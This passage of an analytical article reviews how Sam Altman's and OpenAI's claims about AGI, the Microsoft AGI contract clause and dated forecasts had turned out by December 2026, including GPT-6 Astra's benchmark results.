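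The test is also a strange choice after complaining that AGI was poorly defined. People disagree about which presidents did a good job, and no country is likely to let an AI try the job. A company or laboratory could run the experiment more easily, but it would still take years to see whether the AI had made better decisions.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI couldn't abandon its definitions of AGI as easily as Altman could in an interview, because its contracts with Microsoft depended on one. In a footnote to *Three Observations* in February, Altman wrote that by using the term AGI he did not intend "to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

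The arrangement goes back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's later wording. By 2023, OpenAI's website stated that its board would use the Charter definition to decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover AGI (CryptoSlate, *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). Under those terms, Microsoft would have paid for much of the work leading up to AGI but had no right to AGI itself.

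A private agreement from 2023 reportedly made this much less likely, because it contained the $100 billion profit test. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement also had a definition much like the Charter's, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The Decoder relayed a source's claim that Microsoft would get access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not, and said that the two companies were already considering removing the clause.

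In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a for-profit company. It stood to lose up to $10 billion if it didn't finish by the end of the year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. This put Microsoft in a strong position to ask for changes. OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement on 28 October, the same day as its research goals. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The announcement doesn't include the names of the panel's members or the definition they would use.

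The panel's decision would have mattered less to Microsoft than the old clause did, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But the decision would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments, so OpenAI still had a reason to want it early. If the decision came before the end of 2030, Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

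On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

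| Term | Before October 2025, as reported | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board, subject to a profit test | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | No such decision |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Do not cover AGI | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Commercial terms do not cover AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
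| Cloud services | Not specified | Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to the models last until AGI | OpenAI can use any provider |

The companies seem to have removed the trigger for commercial reasons. OpenAI wanted to offer products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft worried that this would break its contract with OpenAI, according to a report in The Information that The Decoder summarised. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

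The October agreement was still in force when Altman told Kantrowitz in December 2025 that "we built AGIs". Under the clause, a formal declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft if the panel had accepted it, yet the joint statement in February described business as usual. So Altman was probably not claiming that OpenAI had met the contractual definition, whatever he thought of the everyday one.

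### Why Altman turned against the term

Some critics thought Altman had other motives for playing down AGI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, said that calling the term not useful was "a way for the company to steer clear of regulation" while it built ever more powerful models. The newsletter Enlightened Spectator relayed the comment from an August 2025 report in Fortune.

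The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, whether or not anyone calls them AGI, which weakens this explanation. It would make more sense if governments planned to regulate AGI in particular and OpenAI could say that it was building something else. Altman had also defined AGI for senators in May, when avoiding the subject would have been most useful, and he later moved to "superintelligence", which sounds more alarming. OpenAI did keep building more powerful models, as Tegmark said, but that is consistent with all of the explanations.

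The computer scientist Toby Walsh thought companies kept the term AGI to help them raise money. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, made a similar point to CNBC, calling AGI a distraction "promoted by those that need to keep raising astonishing amounts of funding". OpenAI had raised billions of dollars on the promise of AGI, but fundraising better explains why Altman used the term than why he dropped it, especially as the company was reportedly preparing a share sale that would value it at $500 billion.

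Altman may no longer have needed the term to raise money, because a promise of endless exponential progress gives investors a reason to keep paying even after AGI arrives. He had written in *Three Observations* that OpenAI saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop" in the near future, and by December the company planned to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres over many years. This fits the fundraising explanation, although he would have said the same if he simply believed that progress would continue.

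Altman was playing down the question of what AGI is before GPT-5 disappointed people. He said it "doesn't matter" two months before the launch, and he listed GPT-5's shortcomings before the public could try it. His best-known criticism of the term came in the week of the launch, when he was asked whether the model was a step towards AGI. A weak launch might explain why he was blunter in August, but not why he held the view. The suspicion that he dropped the term because of the disappointment also fits badly with his suggestion in December that people agree OpenAI had already built AGI.

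The simplest explanation is that Altman really did find the term unhelpful, and there is good evidence for this from before he claimed to know how to build AGI. He said in January 2024 that nobody agreed what AGI meant, and that November he called it a "badly overloaded word". In the same month, he told a conference held by the research group FinRegLab that asking whether something is AGI or not had become "too coarse as we get closer", according to CNBC.

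Other AI leaders had similar complaints. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written in October 2024 that he preferred "powerful AI" because he found the term AGI imprecise. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told a conference in April 2025 that AGI was three to five years away, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still used the term and was saying that the world was close to AGI.

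But sincere dislike of the term doesn't explain when Altman chose to use it. In January 2025 he called AGI a "very sloppy term" and still gave a date for it. In August, he brought up the term's vagueness when an interviewer asked whether his new model was closer to AGI.

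## How the dated claims had turned out by December 2026

Early in 2026 Altman suggested that OpenAI had built AGI, much as he had to Kantrowitz in December, but this time he took it back. "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," he said in Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), a profile in its February/March issue. A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He thought AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though not a big one, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). When Forbes asked Satya Nadella about the first remark, he laughed and said that AGI was still quite far off and that it wasn't for him or Altman to declare it, as iTiger's *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire* reported. Nadella had a point about declaring it, because the agreement then in force between their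 companies required an expert panel to verify any such declaration.

### From the singularity to an "irrelevant marketing term"

Altman made a bigger claim on the podcast Relentless, in an episode released on 25 July: "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, setting off rapid progress that people might struggle to control. In March 2024 he had said that AGI would bring a major transition, but not one on the level of a singularity. If the singularity had already begun, AGI should have come first, yet a month after the episode he was still waiting for a system that OpenAI would call AGI.

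OpenAI's description of its own work doesn't support the July claim either. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. It also admitted that it didn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.

Altman sounded more cautious in an interview that the podcaster David Senra released on 23 August. "I think I was wrong about a few things," he said, as quoted by Gizmodo. He said the economy had "so much inertia" that people kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

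Altman was talking about how quickly AI disrupts business, though out of context this sounds as if he was withdrawing his AGI dates. Senra had asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, that every business would be up for grabs in 2026. Altman had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. By December 2024 he was already citing inertia as a reason to expect less of it, so he was admitting to quite an old mistake. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* pointed out that he didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong.

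The same month, he gave Time a new date for AGI. He expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system that it would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). This forecast is unusually easy for OpenAI to fulfil, since it doesn't have to release the system and can choose what to call it. He also expected GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship model, to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

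Within days, he dismissed the term AGI as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, a 1 September episode of the Sources podcast. He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and say "Okay, it's there", but he saw no significance in declaring it. He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", as Information Age reported.

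### The "AGI era"

Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment and now thought it had come in bits and pieces. But he thought people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI's arrival to roughly this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

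Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Walsh is probably right, but neither of OpenAI's definitions requires an AI to match people at everything. A system could fail at some things a child can do and still outperform people at most paid work.

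Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. She argued that what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the phrase ranks productivity above care or ethical judgement. She also objected to "generally smarter than humans", asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She didn't believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to support the judgement. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim, but it would also prevent anyone from showing that Astra isn't AGI.

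Brockman had also boasted about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so that it can reuse earlier work. The Next Web treated the gap as a serious problem for OpenAI's claim in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

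The gap matters less than that headline suggests, because people also remember their reasoning from one step to the next, and even the lower score is about eight times the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The more serious limit is that the test covers only part of human intelligence, namely what Walsh called "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". The foundation saw "meaningful progress" in Astra but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

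Altman's latest statements are mostly about what comes after AGI. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November he and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The next day he told an Amazon conference that AI would keep accelerating through 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). In a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", though in July he had said that humanity was already in it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, noted that the singularity has no agreed threshold, so neither version can be checked.

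### Six claims and their results

The first row of the table treats Altman's answer about 2025 as a forecast, as the headlines did, although it probably wasn't one.

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Test | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", when asked what excited him about 2025 | November 2024 | End of 2025 | OpenAI has a system that it literally considers AGI | Missed |
| The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents do something like a worker's job, and companies' output changes noticeably | First part partly met, second part apparently not met |
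| "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | January 2025 | None | Someone at OpenAI builds AGI by roughly the route it had in mind | Open |
| AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2025 | 20 January 2029 | AGI exists anywhere, even if only in a laboratory | Open |
| An AI system that works as a research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | It carries out research tasks under human direction | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
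| An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | August 2026 | End of 2026 | OpenAI applies the term to one of its systems | Open |

**AGI in 2025.** Altman's own statements are enough to show that this prediction failed. Whatever he proposed to Kantrowitz in December 2025, he told Forbes soon afterwards that he hadn't meant a very similar remark literally. If Astra was the first AGI, as Brockman suggested it might be, then AGI arrived in September 2026, eight months after the deadline.

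**Agents at work.** In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of how well AI does work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, which include making spreadsheets and slide decks, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched or beat human experts 13.7% of the time. GPT-5 did so nearly three times as often, or roughly 40% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. AI could therefore do a good deal of professional work by the autumn of 2025, but human experts still did better more often than not. Employees also have to work out which tasks need doing, which is harder to test.

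Agents had changed little even at OpenAI by early 2026. In a late 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked about a system in which people's agents would settle most office matters among themselves. Altman said that OpenAI was "very far" from having this internally. OpenAI later wrote that its median researcher by agent use was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. Other companies are unlikely to have been much further ahead.

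Use inside OpenAI then grew quickly. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort rather than results, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interpreted the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they can replace.

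There was much less sign of change elsewhere. In September 2026 Forlini wrote that letting an AI agent operate a computer was still not a mainstream part of most people's computer work. ABC News had reported in July on thousands of recent job cuts attributed to AI, in industries including technology and airlines, but a job cut doesn't show that an agent now does the work. In December Altman gave a better example, start-ups in which two or three founders use a huge fleet of agents. According to Sanders, Altman said such companies weren't possible at that scale even a year earlier, when his deadline fell. Agents were changing how some people worked by late 2026, but Altman's account suggests that much of the change came too late for his forecast.

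OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result itself.

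The claim is still plausible, because the definition requires so little independence. The evidence is weaker that the system significantly accelerates research, which is what OpenAI wanted when it set the target in October 2025, according to The Decoder. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had also grown a lot. The company says it is making "strong progress" towards the automated AI researcher due in March 2028, which is a much harder goal because that system must work without people directing it.

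**Knowing how to build AGI.** Brockman was even more confident than Altman had been. In spring 2026, he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI" and that "we see line of sight". Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, so building bigger models was still working. But Altman told Forbes that AGI needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, which OpenAI can't already know how to make. His 2025 claim holds only if "know how to build" means knowing the general direction.

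**AGI by January 2029.** Altman's forecast has slightly more than half of its time left. Someone who accepts Brockman's view could already mark it correct. Altman's rough test at the time was a remote worker as good as a great software engineer. An intern that needs direction doesn't pass that test, but it is much closer than anything OpenAI had in January 2025.

The forecast that OpenAI would have an internal AGI by the end of 2026 has about three weeks left. Altman's reported remarks from 30 November to 6 December don't mention such a system. Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI, which comes close to meeting the forecast, but he gave that as a personal view. OpenAI could still meet it by announcing an internal AGI, though outsiders would have little way of checking the claim.

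### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI by OpenAI's definitions?

Astra would have to be "highly autonomous" to meet the Charter definition. It may be in computer security, where OpenAI rated it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. But three days after the launch, OpenAI wrote that its agents "still require significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Most of that work probably involved earlier models, so Astra may need less help. Still, a system that needs correcting within a day's work is far from being able to run a project alone.

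Astra doesn't meet the Charter definition, which also requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to The Next Web (2026), Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 64.6% on a benchmark of scientific workflows. None of these tests covers most occupations. GDPval comes closest, but OpenAI left it out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Even a perfect score on GDPval wouldn't show that Astra could look after a patient or repair a roof.

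It does far better on OpenAI's five levels:

- **Level 1, chatbots:** Astra clearly qualifies.
- **Level 2, reasoners:** Its mathematics results are well beyond "human-level problem-solving" for almost anyone.
- **Level 3, agents:** It qualifies on the short definition, "systems that can take actions", because it can operate ordinary software. The fuller description, several days of acting for a user, is less certain.
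- **Level 4, innovators:** Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, so it meets the short definition, "AI that can aid in invention". How far it can develop innovations by itself depends on how much of such work people do.
- **Level 5, organizations:** It doesn't qualify. People at OpenAI still decide what to work on and which results to trust.

By the short definitions, OpenAI went from level 1 to level 4 in a little over two years. Brockman also has a reasonable case under the 2023 definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans". Altman told Senra that the smartest people were about as smart as the smartest models, which would make those models smarter than nearly everyone else.

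### Altman and other forecasters

Gary Marcus predicted in January 2025 that there would be no AGI that year, and he was right even by Altman's account. He had also doubted that AI models could learn to handle unfamiliar kinds of problems, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which is built around unfamiliar environments, are evidence against that.

Elon Musk and Dario Amodei were bolder than Altman, both having said that AI might outsmart humans by 2026. Their predictions are defensible if "outsmart" means being generally smarter, but look too early if it means doing most paid work better than people. Altman was also more cautious than Lütke about business in 2026. He told Senra that many software businesses, but not all businesses, were up for grabs.

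Altman's own record is mixed. He was too early in naming 2025 for AGI, if he meant that as a forecast, and in expecting agents to change companies' output. He did better on research. OpenAI met its intern target on time, by its own measurements, and his June 2025 prediction that agents would help to discover new knowledge in 2026, "at least in some small ways", now looks cautious.

Altman also helps decide what OpenAI builds, so whether the company meets its own target depends partly on his decisions. An outside critic such as Marcus has no such control over the results he predicts.
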